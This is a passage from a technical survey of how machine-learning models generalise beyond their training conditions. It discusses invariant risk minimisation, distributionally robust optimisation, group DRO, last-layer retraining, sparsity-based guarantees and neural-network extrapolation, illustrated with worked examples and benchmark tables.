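has no penalty at either site. In fact, it would have no penalty at any site, however reliable the shortcut was there, so adding more sites would not help. Its errors in training are 0.30 and 0.33, and the best rule that uses only the stable cue has an error of 0.36, so IRMv1 chooses the mixed rule. If the shortcut is right only 10% of the time in deployment, the mixed rule's error rises to 0.76. (The stable cue still decides the sign of the output, so yes-or-no answers do not change in this example, only the confidence behind them.)

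The full version of IRM would reject this rule, because if the final predictor could transform the output in any way, the best transformation would differ between the two sites. IRMv1 checks only whether rescaling the output helps. Arjovsky and colleagues had themselves warned that such a restricted check might let non-invariant predictors through.

Zhou and colleagues found a related weakness when they added IRM's requirement to a training objective that rewards a network for keeping classes apart. A representation based only on the background met the requirement in every training environment, even though the background predicted the label more reliably in some environments than in others. A classifier using this representation could be wrong on almost every input when the background's relation to the label reversed.

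All these methods also need the shortcut to vary across training environments. If every hospital in the training data puts the same marker on its pneumonia X-rays, the marker will appear invariant. Similarly, the link between success and reward is constant across an agent's training tasks. Zhao adds that an invariance objective can fail when the environments do not expose the relevant mechanism, or when the representation collapses to features that are stable but useless.

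### Ordinary training does as well on the benchmarks

Ishaan Gulrajani and David Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran the comparison in which carefully tuned ERM matched specialised methods. Their test bed, DomainBed, compares methods using the same data sets, networks and tuning effort. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, IRM also had no consistent advantage on WILDS, a collection of data sets with naturally occurring shifts.

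Choosing λ is part of the difficulty. On held-out data from the two training valleys, the pooled river rule has an average error of 0.71 and the rain rule 2.5. A developer who tunes λ on such data will set it to zero, which turns IRM back into ERM. Holding out a whole environment is a better test, but only if the shortcut behaves differently there. DomainBed's results depended heavily on how the researchers chose settings like λ.

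In *Against All Likelihood* (2026), Lopez-Paz now describes the evidence that IRM improves on ERM as limited. He attributes this to a single label per example containing too little information to identify a mechanism, and to the two-level problem being hard to solve. He still defends the principle that truth is found in what stays the same across contexts.

Nastl and Hardt challenged the principle more directly in a 2024 comparison of models on 16 prediction tasks based on tables of records, such as predicting hospital readmission or who receives food stamps. They sorted each task's features into groups, from those that are clearly causes of the outcome to those that are probably effects of it or merely correlated with it. Models that used all features did better than models that used only causes, both in familiar conditions and in new ones. If causal relations survive shifts better, models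 that use only causes should lose less accuracy in new places and may end up ahead.

*When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on data sets of this kind. The table shows three methods' average accuracy in new environments.

| Method | Clear causes only | Clear and arguable causes | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees (ERM) | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
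| Neural network (ERM) | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| IRM | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |

For the two ERM methods, nearly all of the gain came from adding the arguable causes. Adding the remaining features raised the trees' accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered the neural network's by 0.5. The strict list of causes may have left out too many real ones, so these results are weak evidence that effects and other correlates help under a shift. IRM's low scores are also a poor measure of its potential, because they are averages over random settings, to which these methods are sensitive. V-REx scored only 60% with all features even under familiar conditions, which suggests that its training had gone wrong.

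The river example shows how features that are not causes can help in a new environment. The pooled rule predicts better than the rain rule as long as the variance of the cellar noise is less than 1.8 times that of the river noise. In the valley with v = 4, the cellars could become seven times as noisy before ignoring them would improve predictions. The argument for using only causes concerns the worst possible shift, and the shifts between American states in these data sets were apparently much milder than that.

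### Hidden causes

Reddy and colleagues offer hidden confounding as another explanation, as does a version published in January 2026. A *confounder* is a variable that influences both the features and the outcome. For example, a state's economic policy may affect both household income and who receives food stamps. If such a variable is missing from the data and differs between environments, the relation between the features and the outcome can differ in every environment, even for features that are true causes.

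Suppose that Y = X − 2U, where U is a hidden variable that is constant within each region and also raises X. In one region U is 0 and X averages 0. In another U is 10 and X averages 10. Within each region, Y rises by 1 when X rises by 1. But Y averages 0 in the first region and −10 in the second, so a line through the pooled data slopes downwards. The right rule based on X alone is Y = X in the first region and Y = X − 20 in the second, so there is no single rule for an invariance method to find. In a simulation of this kind, IRM and V-REx learned the wrong trend, as ordinary regression did.

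Reddy and colleagues propose learning how the relation depends on the environment. In this example, the rule "Y equals X minus twice the region's average X" is right in both regions, and applying it in a third requires only unlabelled inputs from there. Features that are not causes may also contain information about U, so they can help too. The method still assumes an invariant relation, though a different one, because the new rule works in the third region only if U affects the average of X there in the same way as before.

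The example proves that hidden confounding can defeat invariance methods, but the evidence that it explains the benchmark results is weaker. Reddy and colleagues found every common type of shift in eight real data sets and took this as a sign of hidden confounders, but other changes, such as new eligibility rules for food stamps, could produce the same pattern. Some of their estimates of how much information the environment adds about the outcome once the features are known also can't be right. In the 2025 version, the estimates were about 2 in seven of the eight data sets, but information about a yes-or-no outcome can't exceed one bit.

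### Where invariance methods succeed

Defenders of invariance methods reply that most benchmarks, including many with accuracy on the line, lack the harmful shifts these methods were built for. Results also depend on the training environments. Grunenwald and colleagues cite a 2021 study by Dranker and co-authors that tested IRM on models that judge whether one sentence implies another. IRM helped little when the environments were genres of text, and did better when the researchers built environments that differed in how common a known bias was.

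Grunenwald and colleagues designed their own text experiments in this way, and IRM was the method that beat ordinary training (ERM) in all nine set-ups. In three of them, a planted token matched the label 70% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and never in the test. Other set-ups created the shortcut through a hidden common cause or through biased selection of examples. Ignoring the shortcut made IRM 2 to 12 points less accurate than ERM on data like the training data. Training changed only a linear final layer, so the experiments did not test whether IRM can find stable features, which is where the non-linear failure theorem applies.

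IRM's success with a hidden common cause is consistent with Reddy and colleagues because the two hidden causes behave differently. In the text experiments, the hidden variable had the same distribution and the same effect on the label in every environment. Only its link to the planted shortcut changed, so the relation between the remaining text and the label stayed the same. In the regional example, the hidden variable itself changed, and no such stable relation was left.

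Real shortcuts may also carry useful information. Grunenwald and colleagues tested actors' names in film descriptions, which can be a misleading cue to a film's genre but also mean something, and found that the strength of the penalty then needed careful tuning. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, explain when a suitable strength exists. In their simplest model, one type of invariance penalty removes a feature completely once its strength λ exceeds

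λ_c = (a²/μ − μ) / γ,

where a measures how well the feature predicts the answer, γ how much it varies between environments, and μ the strength of an ordinary penalty on large weights. Let μ be 0.1. A shortcut with a = 0.8 and γ = 0.5 disappears at λ = 12.6, and a weaker but steadier feature with a = 0.6 and γ = 0.05 disappears at λ = 70. Any strength between the two values removes the shortcut and keeps the stable feature. If the stable feature had γ = 0.4, it would disappear first, at 8.75, and no strength would give the desired result. Wang and colleagues add that a limited number of training environments does not determine these sensitivities uniquely without further assumptions about causes.

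Someone also has to supply the environments. *Deceptive Risk Minimization* (Majumdar, 2025) instead uses the order in which people collected the data. For example, the table in a robot's demonstrations might change colour slightly twice during recording. The method trains a network to do the task while hiding such changes from a detector that looks for shifts in the data. It needs no labelled environments, but the changes during recording must be milder versions of those in deployment. The method can also hide too much. In the river example, rainfall varies more in one valley than in the other, so the method would penalise use of the one feature that works everywhere.

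Lopez-Paz suggests that language models could generate environments themselves. A model would answer the same question from several perspectives, for example as three kinds of medical specialist, and keep only what the answers have in common. He presents this as a sketch, without experiments. He also notes that different prompts to one model are not independent sources, so comparing the answers may reveal effects of the question's framing but not errors that run through all of the model's training text.

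## Does training for the worst case remove the need for similar conditions?

Invariance methods look for one relation that holds everywhere. *Distributionally robust optimisation* (DRO) instead starts from the conditions that a model might meet, and trains it to do as well as possible under the worst of them:

minimise, over models f, the largest value of R_Q(f) among all distributions Q in the set 𝒬.

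R_Q(f) is the model's average loss under Q, and developers choose 𝒬, the *ambiguity set*, in advance. If 𝒬 contains only the training distribution, training for the worst case is the same as ordinary training. If 𝒬 contains the deployment distribution, the model's worst-case loss over 𝒬 is an upper limit on its deployment loss.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) traces the idea to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so the set of all distributions that match them always includes implausible ones. Later researchers therefore built their sets around the available data.

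### Two groups

In the two-cue example, the shortcut is right on 90% of the training data and the stable cue on 80%. We can split the data into a group where the shortcut is right and a group where it is wrong. The cues' errors are independent, so the stable cue is right 80% of the time in both groups.

| Rule | Error where shortcut is right | Error where shortcut is wrong | Average training error | Worst-group error |
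|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shortcut | 0% | 100% | 10% | 100% |
| Follow the stable cue | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

ERM selects the rule with the lowest average error, which is the shortcut. DRO over all mixtures of the two groups selects the rule with the lowest worst-group error, which is the stable cue. The stable cue has a 20% error rate in every mixture, including the one where the shortcut is right only 20% of the time. But if the shortcut stays reliable, the stable cue makes twice as many errors as the shortcut would.

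This works only because the learner knows which group each example belongs to. Suppose it knows only that any example might be up to twice as common in deployment. The worst case for each rule is then that its own mistakes become twice as common, which gives errors of 20% for the shortcut and 40% for the stable cue. The shortcut still wins. If we simply count mistakes, such a set can never reverse ERM's ranking, because the rule with more mistakes always has more to lose. (Losses that also depend on confidence can change the choice.)

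The same contrast appears in an experiment on predicting income from census records. In *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025), worst-group accuracy was 8% for ERM, nearly zero for DRO with a general-purpose set, and 56% for DRO over known groups.

### What each set leaves out

| Ambiguity set | What may change | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
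| Reweightings of the training data | How common each example is, within a limit | Inputs that the training data lack |
| Distributions within a transport distance | The inputs themselves, within a limit | Larger changes |
| Mixtures of known groups | How common each group is | New groups, and changes inside a group |

A reweighting set usually contains every distribution whose *divergence* from the training data (a measure of how much the probabilities differ) is within some limit. *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance* (2016) points out that under common divergences, an input with probability zero in the data has probability zero in every distribution in the set. In the red-pixel example, no distribution in such a set would contain a yellow pixel.

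A *transport* distance, such as the Wasserstein distance, measures how far examples would have to move to turn one distribution into another. Recolouring one pixel is a small move, so a transport set can include photos with a yellow pixel. If a photo keeps its label when the pixel is recoloured, "cat XOR pixel colour" gets all the yellow-pixel photos wrong and "cat" gets them right, so DRO picks "cat".

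No algorithm can solve this problem from the data alone. Training for the worst case also relies on the assumption that changing a pixel doesn't change the label. If the XOR rule were correct, the same training would pick the wrong rule.

### Group DRO

The loss on a mixture of groups is a weighted average of the groups' losses, so it is highest when the mixture contains only the group with the highest loss. *Group DRO* therefore minimises the highest group loss. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a practical algorithm that gives each group a weight, raises the weights of groups with high losses, and multiplies each example's update by its group's weight.

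The main test was Waterbirds, a set of bird photos with artificial backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training photos show waterbirds on land. The table gives accuracy on the worst group.

| Training method | ERM, training photos | ERM, new photos | Group DRO, training photos | Group DRO, new photos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100% | 60.0% | 100% | 76.9% |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 35.7% | 21.3% | 97.5% | 84.6% |
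| Stopping after one pass | 7.1% | 6.7% | 74.2% | 86.0% |

A large network can fit every training photo, which brings both its average loss and its worst-group loss close to zero and leaves group DRO almost nothing to improve. Under standard training on the celebrity photos, ERM and group DRO both reached 41.1% accuracy on the worst group. Strong regularisation stops the network from fitting every photo, so lowering the loss on some groups raises it on others. ERM then lowers the average loss at the expense of the rare group, while group DRO keeps the loss on that group down.

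Small groups are also easier to overfit, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land but only about 0.03 for the largest group. Worst-group accuracy with the strong penalty rose from 84.6% to 90.5%.

After a wider search over settings, group DRO reached 91.4% on the worst group, compared with 63.7% for ERM, while average accuracy fell from 97.0% to 93.5%. Ordinary training with equal sampling from each group reached 88.0% on the worst group, so much of the gain came from balance alone. On a language task, however, equal sampling scored 64.8% on the worst group, compared with 66.4% for ERM and 77.7% for group DRO.

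Training with fixed weights on the groups cannot always replace training for the worst case. Suppose there are two groups and three candidate rules. The first rule has losses of 0 and 1 on the groups, the second has losses of 1 and 0, and the third has a loss of 0.6 on both. The third rule has the best worst case. But for any weights that add up to one, its weighted loss is 0.6, while one of the first two rules has a weighted loss of at most 0.5, so weighted training never selects the third. Sagawa and colleagues give a similar example. They also prove that suitable weights exist when the loss is convex, but the loss is not convex for neural networks.

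### Retraining the last layer

A network's last layer assigns weights to the features that earlier layers compute. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) examines whether ERM fails to learn the stable features or only gives them too little weight. When networks trained on Waterbirds were tested on the same kinds of birds against plain grey, worst-group accuracy rose from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network whose training photos had always shown the matching background, it rose from 38.4% to 94%. A network trained only on birds against grey reached 95.5%, so the other networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well, even though the background offered a shortcut.

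This suggests a remedy that needs little extra computation. Developers train a network with ERM, discard its last layer, and fit a new one on a small data set in which all groups are equally common.

| Worst-group accuracy | ERM | Last layer retrained | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% |
| Celebrity hair colour | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% |
| Relations between sentences | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% |

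The results modify the earlier account of simplicity bias by showing that a network can ignore a complex cue in its answers and still represent it internally, though it does not always do so. Kirichenko and colleagues made images with a simple digit on top and a harder picture below. Retraining recovered the harder cue well in most cases, but not when the digit had perfectly predicted the label and the harder picture was a photo of a car or truck.

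Some biases also originate in layers before the last. When shape and texture pointed to different objects, a standard ImageNet network classified by shape 21% of the time. Retraining its last layer on images without their natural textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on those images gave 81%. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) found that, on medical data, retraining the last layer can improve results for the worst group but remains susceptible to shortcuts.

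### Most environments instead of all

A model that prepares for the worst environment may do needlessly badly in all the others. Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, propose a compromise. Instead of the largest loss, they minimise the loss that a model stays below in a fraction α of environments:

minimise t over f and t, such that the probability that R_e(f) ≤ t is at least α,

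where e is a randomly drawn environment. Setting α = 1 gives the worst case, and α = 0.5 gives the median.

Suppose losses follow a normal distribution across environments. Model A has a mean loss of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and model B has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 0.2. If we compare the α-quantiles of their losses, A is better at α = 0.5 (1.0 against 1.2), and B is better at α = 0.9 (1.46 against 1.64). As α approaches 1, the standard deviation matters more than the mean, and the method favours equal losses across environments, as V-REx does. The practical algorithm, EQRM, smooths the distribution of training losses so that its tail extends beyond the largest loss seen in training.

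Eastwood and colleagues tested EQRM on iWildCam, where models identify 182 animal species in photos from automatic cameras. They trained on 243 cameras and tested on 48 others. The table shows losses, so lower is better.

| Method | Average | Median camera | 90th percentile | Worst camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1.31 | 0.76 | 2.73 | 5.25 |
| Group DRO | 1.73 | 1.65 | 3.36 | 5.54 |
| EQRM, α = 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.63 | 1.81 | 4.48 |
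| EQRM, α = 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.64 | 2.00 | 3.55 |

Group DRO did worse than ERM even on the worst test camera. It minimises loss on the worst *training* camera, and the test cameras were new. EQRM's lower average loss is surprising, since the method is not designed to minimise the average. Eastwood and colleagues suggest that 48 cameras may be too few to be representative, or that the test cameras were harder than a random sample would be. On a data set of molecules, ERM had the lowest average loss, but EQRM with α = 0.99 cut the worst loss from 16.0 to 7.2.

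α has its intended meaning only if training and deployment environments are independent draws from the same population. The classic guarantee depends on the same assumption, applied to papayas instead of cameras or hospitals. Eastwood and colleagues concede that the assumption rarely holds, but developers can come closer to meeting it, for example by training a model on data from 100 randomly chosen US hospitals before deploying it in all US hospitals.

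### Who supplies the groups?

Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, and people can't label a shortcut they haven't noticed. The labels don't have to be perfect, though. On the celebrity photos, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the sex label with "wearing lipstick" and added four irrelevant attributes, which made 64 groups. Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the original four groups was then 78.9%, compared with 86.7% using the correct label and 37.8% for ERM.

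Other methods infer the groups, for instance by treating examples with high losses as a minority. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) compares its own method with nine others on three data sets. On the celebrity photos, four methods that trained without group labels scored between 81.5% and 89.8% on the worst group, compared with 89.3% for group DRO and 47.7% for ERM. But such methods usually still need some group labels. *ProME* (2026) proposes another method of this type and uses group labels in the validation data to choose between models.

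Methods that don't use true group labels have done less well on tabular data. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (2026) compares several on five data sets. An ordinary neural network had an average worst-group score of 44.7, while three DRO methods scored 43.2, 45.6 and 47.8. All three DRO methods had lower mean scores than the ordinary network.

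It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from worst-case training itself. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (Medina, Miñoza and Ibañez, 2026) reports worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds of 86.0% for group DRO, 85.4% for a method that aligns features across environments, and 84.4% for IRM. ERM scored 24%, with large differences between runs. But ERM sampled the training data at random, while the other methods sampled groups or environments equally, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the objectives from the effect of the sampling.

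### Too wide or too narrow

Yu and colleagues describe DRO as over-pessimistic. In the two-cue example, if any training example may become ten times as common, both rules have a worst-case error of 100%, so worst-case error gives no reason to prefer either. One response is to shrink the uncertainty set as data accumulate, which Kuhn and colleagues describe as an advantage of sets built around the data. Shrinking the set still protects against errors from a small sample, but if conditions change in deployment, the set has to stay wide enough to include the change.

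Another reply is to allow fewer kinds of change. Marginal DRO, discussed in *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), lets the mix of inputs change but keeps the correct answer for each input fixed. Letting only the mix of known groups change is more restrictive still, but a narrow set of allowed changes may not include the shift that occurs.

Eastwood and colleagues show this with coloured digits. Colour predicted the class 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test, while shape predicted it 75% of the time in all three. With the two training environments as groups, the worst-group error is 20% for a model that follows colour and 25% for one that follows shape, so group DRO trains the model to use colour. Its test accuracy was 29%, about the same as ERM's, while V-REx reached 72%. Group DRO covers only mixtures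 of the training environments, and colour is right between 80% and 90% of the time in all of them, so the test conditions lie outside what it covers.

As Jo and colleagues note, risk extrapolation also allows negative weights. Weighting the first environment by 8 and the second by −7 gives a colour reliability of 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%, the same as in the test conditions. Regrouping the data also works. When they grouped similar digits by class and colour, group DRO reached 73% accuracy on the worst group.

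Even the right groups do not help if the examples in them change between training and testing. Jo and colleagues trained on blond men without glasses and tested on blond men with glasses. In another test, they rotated the rarest group of digits by 90 degrees. The table shows worst-group accuracy.

| Method | Celebrities, standard | Blond men with glasses | Digits, standard | Rare digits rotated |
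|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 89.3% | 59.8% | 73.1% | 65.9% |
| Last layer retrained on training data | 80.7% | 50.3% | 59.8% | 28.0% |
| Group DRO plus transport within groups | 90.4% | 72.1% | 73.6% | 71.8% |

The last row is their own method, which lets each example move a limited distance in the network's internal representation, and further if its group is small. It was the most robust of the methods they tested under these shifts, but still lost 18 points on men with glasses.

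### Choosing the set

Worst-case training therefore still assumes a relation between training and deployment, namely that deployment conditions lie in or close to the chosen set. Developers can at least inspect this assumption before deployment. This is easy when the set is a list of groups, which they can check against what people know about a hospital or a camera network, but much harder when the set is defined by a distance in a neural network's internal representation. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (2025) recommends building the set from the changes that people expect in the task instead of using an abstract distance.

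*Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) groups patients by which tests their doctors ordered. The sizes of these groups depend on medical practice, which changes over time, so there is a good reason to prepare for any mixture of the groups. But if doctors start to order a test for healthier patients, the patients within each group change as well, and the set of mixtures may no longer cover the hospital's conditions.

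## Which built-in preferences make a learned rule hold outside its training range?

Worst-case training protects a model only against changes that its developers have anticipated. Many rules fit the training data, and the model's answers on other new inputs depend on which one it has learned. *Inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer one of these rules to the others. One example is simplicity bias, which can lead to shortcuts. Researchers have also studied more specific preferences, and for some of these they can prove when the learned rule will hold in new conditions.

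### A preference for few features

In the red-pixel example, the right rule depends on one feature, the animal, while the wrong rule also depends on the pixel. "Grue" likewise depends on the date as well as the stone. Aaronson and colleagues base a theorem on this difference. Suppose each input has n features and the true rule depends on at most k of them. The learner considers only *sparse* rules, which here means rules that also use at most k features. Let d be the VC dimension of the rules available for any fixed choice of k features. For some constant C, suppose the number of training examples satisfies

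m ≥ C · ((d + k log n) / ε) · log(1 / (δε)).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every sparse rule that fits all the examples has an error of at most ε on any deployment distribution that matches training on the features that either the learned rule or the true rule uses. There are at most 2k of these features. The others can change in any way, even to values that never occurred in training.

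The proof starts from the fact that there are at most n^k ways to choose k of the n features. Pooling the rules from all these choices gives a VC dimension of at most 4d + 10k ln n, and going from a thousand features to a million only doubles the second term. The classic guarantee then limits how often the learned rule and the true rule disagree on the training distribution. Whether they disagree on an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses, so if those features have the same joint distribution in deployment, the disagreement rate is the same too.

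For the guarantee to hold, deployment must match training on the features the learned rule uses as well as those the true rule uses. In the red-pixel example, the mix of cats and dogs can stay the same while "cat XOR pixel colour" goes from always right to always wrong, because it also uses the pixel. This rule is not a candidate if k is 1. It is a candidate and fits the data if k is 2, but its guarantee then covers only deployments in which the pixel stays red. Developers may be able to find out which features a learned rule uses, but they usually don't know which ones the true rule uses.

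The theorem also has a version for distributions that overlap without matching exactly, and for tasks in which no rule is perfect. Let r be the weight ratio on the relevant features, opt the lowest training error of any sparse rule, and λ the best joint error. With enough data, the deployment error is at most

(opt + λ) / r + ε.

If opt is 2%, λ is 5% and r is 0.5, the bound is 14% plus ε. Unlike the earlier bound from domain adaptation, it has no discrepancy term that an irrelevant pixel could push to its maximum. But λ still depends on the correct answers in deployment.

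Sparsity can also favour the wrong rule. If a metal marker predicts pneumonia perfectly in the training X-rays, a rule that checks only the marker needs a few pixels instead of the thousands needed to examine the lungs. The theorem does not cover a hospital where the marker no longer predicts the disease, because the joint distribution of the relevant features has changed.

### Few directions instead of few features

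A rule may depend on only a few quantities, each computed from many features. The first layer of a neural network, for example, computes weighted sums of all its inputs. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to *subspace juntas*, rules that depend on the input only through k such sums. Deployment data then has to match training data only on the sums that the two rules use.

With the extension, the number of examples needed can grow in proportion to n instead of the logarithm of n, so going from a thousand inputs to a million can require a thousand times as many examples. This is unavoidable, because even rules that compare a single weighted sum with zero have a VC dimension of n. The rule applied to the sums must also be fairly simple, because a wave that alternates between 0 and 1 forever gives an infinite VC dimension even with one sum.

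A preference for rules that use few directions is also weaker than a preference for rules that use few features. If we code "cat" as 1 and "dog" as 0, and a yellow pixel as 1 and a red one as 0, the XOR rule answers "cat" exactly when the two numbers add up to 1. It therefore depends on only one direction, the sum, and the right rule also depends on only one. The preference for few directions doesn't rule out XOR unless the learner also prefers simple rules for turning the sum into an answer.

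### From California to Texas

To test whether sparse models hold up better in practice, the researchers used 2024 US census data to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained logistic regressions on Californians and tested them on 58,797 Texans. The data had 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the features normally used for this task. A penalty on the weights controlled how many columns a model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on people above the threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

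| Columns used | New Californians | Texans |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 604 | 87.7% | 85.4% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

The last four models score almost the same on California data, but their accuracies in Texas differ by up to 9.5 points. The denser models also used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states. The model with 449 columns had the best score on new Californians, so a developer who chose by that score would still have done well.

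The result is only loosely connected to the theorem. Aaronson and colleagues compared the states one column at a time, but the theorem is about the joint distribution, and they describe the result as an association. The penalty also keeps the weights small. Accuracy in Texas fell from 82.9% with 672 columns to 77.3% with 702, but the penalty on the larger model was also 200 times weaker, so larger weights may explain part of the drop.

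### Does this answer Goodman?

The theorem explains why a learner should prefer "green" to "grue" if its features are the date and the type of stone. Goodman's reply that simplicity depends on the language one starts from applies here too. Suppose a sensor reports 1 for emeralds and 0 for sapphires until 2030, and the reverse after that. If the learner's features are the date and this reading, the "grue" rule uses only the reading while the "green" rule needs both, so a preference for few features would select "grue".

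Aaronson and colleagues accept this dependence. They first assume that a learner always perceives the world through distinguished features, such as sight and hearing. This is reasonable for people and for cameras, whose sensors aren't designed to swap colours in 2030. But a camera's features are its pixels, and telling a cat from a dog takes thousands of them. "Cat or dog" is a single feature only in the toy example. In a real network, a feature like that exists only in the internal layers, and the training we are trying to explain produced it. The theorem therefore answers Goodman's riddle for a given set of features but doesn't explain why a network learns suitable ones.

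### Straight lines beyond the data

The sparsity theorem does not help when a relevant feature goes outside its training range, for instance when a model that learned from small numbers receives large ones. How a network behaves outside that range depends on its components. Many networks consist of *ReLU* units, which compute a weighted sum of their inputs and output the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. As an input moves away from the origin in a straight line, each unit's output eventually stays positive or stays at zero. From then on, the network's output changes at a constant rate.

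Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that a network's predictions quickly approach a straight line outside the training data. For very wide networks with two layers, they proved that the slope gets within ε of its final value at a distance proportional to 1/ε. In their experiments with networks of various sizes, a straight line explained more than 99% of the variation in the predictions just outside the training data, so the networks failed to extrapolate quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. For example, suppose a network learns y = x² for x up to 2, then continues at the slope it has reached, 4. At x = 10 it predicts 4 + 4 × 8 = 36, but the right answer is 100.

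This preference suits tasks where the true function is linear, but only with the right training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a wide network learns a linear function everywhere if its training inputs cover every direction from the origin. When they held one input constant in training, or allowed some inputs to take only positive values, errors outside the training range were much larger. They suggest that shortcuts harm generalisation for a similar reason. If camels appear only in deserts, the training data contain no direction that combines a camel with grass.

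Networks built from tanh units, which level off for large inputs, extrapolated the tanh function well and other functions badly. Networks with units that square their input extrapolated a quadratic function when they had two layers but not when they had four, because extra layers produce higher powers of the input.

### Building in the shape of an algorithm

Most useful functions are not linear, but many algorithms alternate between linear steps and a few fixed non-linear ones. If developers build the non-linear steps into the network, it only has to learn the linear ones, which it can extrapolate. Xu and colleagues call this *linear algorithmic alignment*.

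Their main example is finding shortest paths in a road network. The Bellman-Ford algorithm starts with a distance of zero for the starting town and infinity for all others. It then repeatedly updates every town v:

distance(v) = the minimum, over v itself and its neighbours u, of distance(u) + length of the road from u to v.

Suppose direct roads from the start to towns A and B are 2 km and 7 km long, and a 3 km road connects A and B. After one round, the shortest known distance from the start to B is 7 km. After two rounds it is 5 km, because the route through A is 2 + 3 km.

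A *graph neural network* has a similar structure. Each node repeatedly combines information from its neighbours, using small networks learned from data. If the node takes the minimum, the learned parts only have to add two numbers. The more common design takes a sum, so the learned parts have to approximate a minimum, which is not linear. Both designs did well within the training range, but only the network that took minimums extrapolated well to graphs with new sizes, structures and road lengths.

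Developers can also build the non-linear step into the inputs. In a simulation of bodies moving under gravity, Xu and colleagues gave the network the gravitational pull between each pair of bodies. This added no new information, because the pull can be calculated from the masses and positions the network already had, but the network extrapolated better to unfamiliar masses and distances.

Nerem, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths*, proved a guarantee based on this observation. They trained a network that takes minimums on a few small graphs and penalised every non-zero weight. They calculated how many non-zero weights the Bellman-Ford shortest-path algorithm needs, and chose training graphs that no network with fewer can solve. A network close to the lowest possible loss must therefore carry out Bellman-Ford. If the training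 graphs have M reachable nodes and the loss is within a sufficiently small ε of the minimum, every distance the network computes, on any graph, is correct to within a factor of 1 ± Mε. With 50 nodes and an ε of 0.0001, the error is at most 0.5%.

In their experiments, they used a more practical penalty on the size of the weights and trained networks to perform two rounds of the algorithm. The table shows relative errors on random graphs with 1,000 nodes. To perform six rounds, they applied each network three times in a row.

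| Training | Two rounds | Six rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without penalty | 1.8% | 9.5% |
| With penalty | 0.4% | 0.4% |

The right architecture alone was therefore not enough, because small errors built up when the network repeated its steps. The method also requires knowing the algorithm in advance, and anyone who knows Bellman-Ford can run it directly. Nerem and colleagues see the trained network mainly as a component of larger systems. The same design would be wrong for other tasks, such as counting a town's neighbours, because a network that takes minimums gets the same result from three identical neighbours as from thirty.

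### Features that select one continuation

Aguilar and colleagues regard choices like these as a form of evidence, one that the data cannot supply. A developer chooses how to represent the inputs and answers, and which type of model to use to connect them. Together these choices select one continuation from all those that fit the data. One such choice in the sine experiment was to replace x with sin x and cos x. The same replacement also worked on TabPFN, a pretrained model for tables, with no further training, and reduced its error outside the window from 226% to 0.1%.

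The researchers also tested the idea on real data using Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to its distance from its star and the star's mass. They trained models on 1,881 planets that orbit their stars at less than half the Earth's distance from the Sun, then tested them on 481 planets further out. A neural network that received the raw distances and masses had an error of 79%. A linear regression on the logarithms of these quantities had an error of 3.8%, because the law becomes a straight line in logarithms. But a neural network that received the same logarithms still had an error of 61%, because it did not extend the straight line correctly beyond the training range.

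On the Camelyon17 tumour images, a network had an AUC of 0.754 at a new hospital. Redrawing every image in the stain colours of a single training image, to remove differences in staining between hospitals, raised the AUC to 0.984. A random colour change of the same mathematical form gave an AUC of only 0.631. The stain correction should also work at other hospitals, because the chemistry of the dye has nothing to do with whether a patient has a tumour.

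A nearly correct built-in preference can be much worse than a correct one, and training data may not show the difference. In an artificial task with repeating patterns, features with exactly the right frequency gave an error of 0.008 outside the training range, compared with 0.554 for raw inputs. Features with a frequency 10% too low gave an error of 0.258, although they fit the training range better than the exact features did. In another version, four inputs interacted. Giving the network the right features for only some of them led to errors of 0.50 to 0.60, compared with 0.35 for raw inputs.

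### Symmetry

A *symmetry* of a task is a change to the input that leaves the right answer the same. For example, moving a cat to the other side of a photo doesn't change the correct label. Convolutional networks, which dominated image recognition in the 2010s, apply the same small filters at every position, so they can recognise a pattern in one corner after learning it in another.

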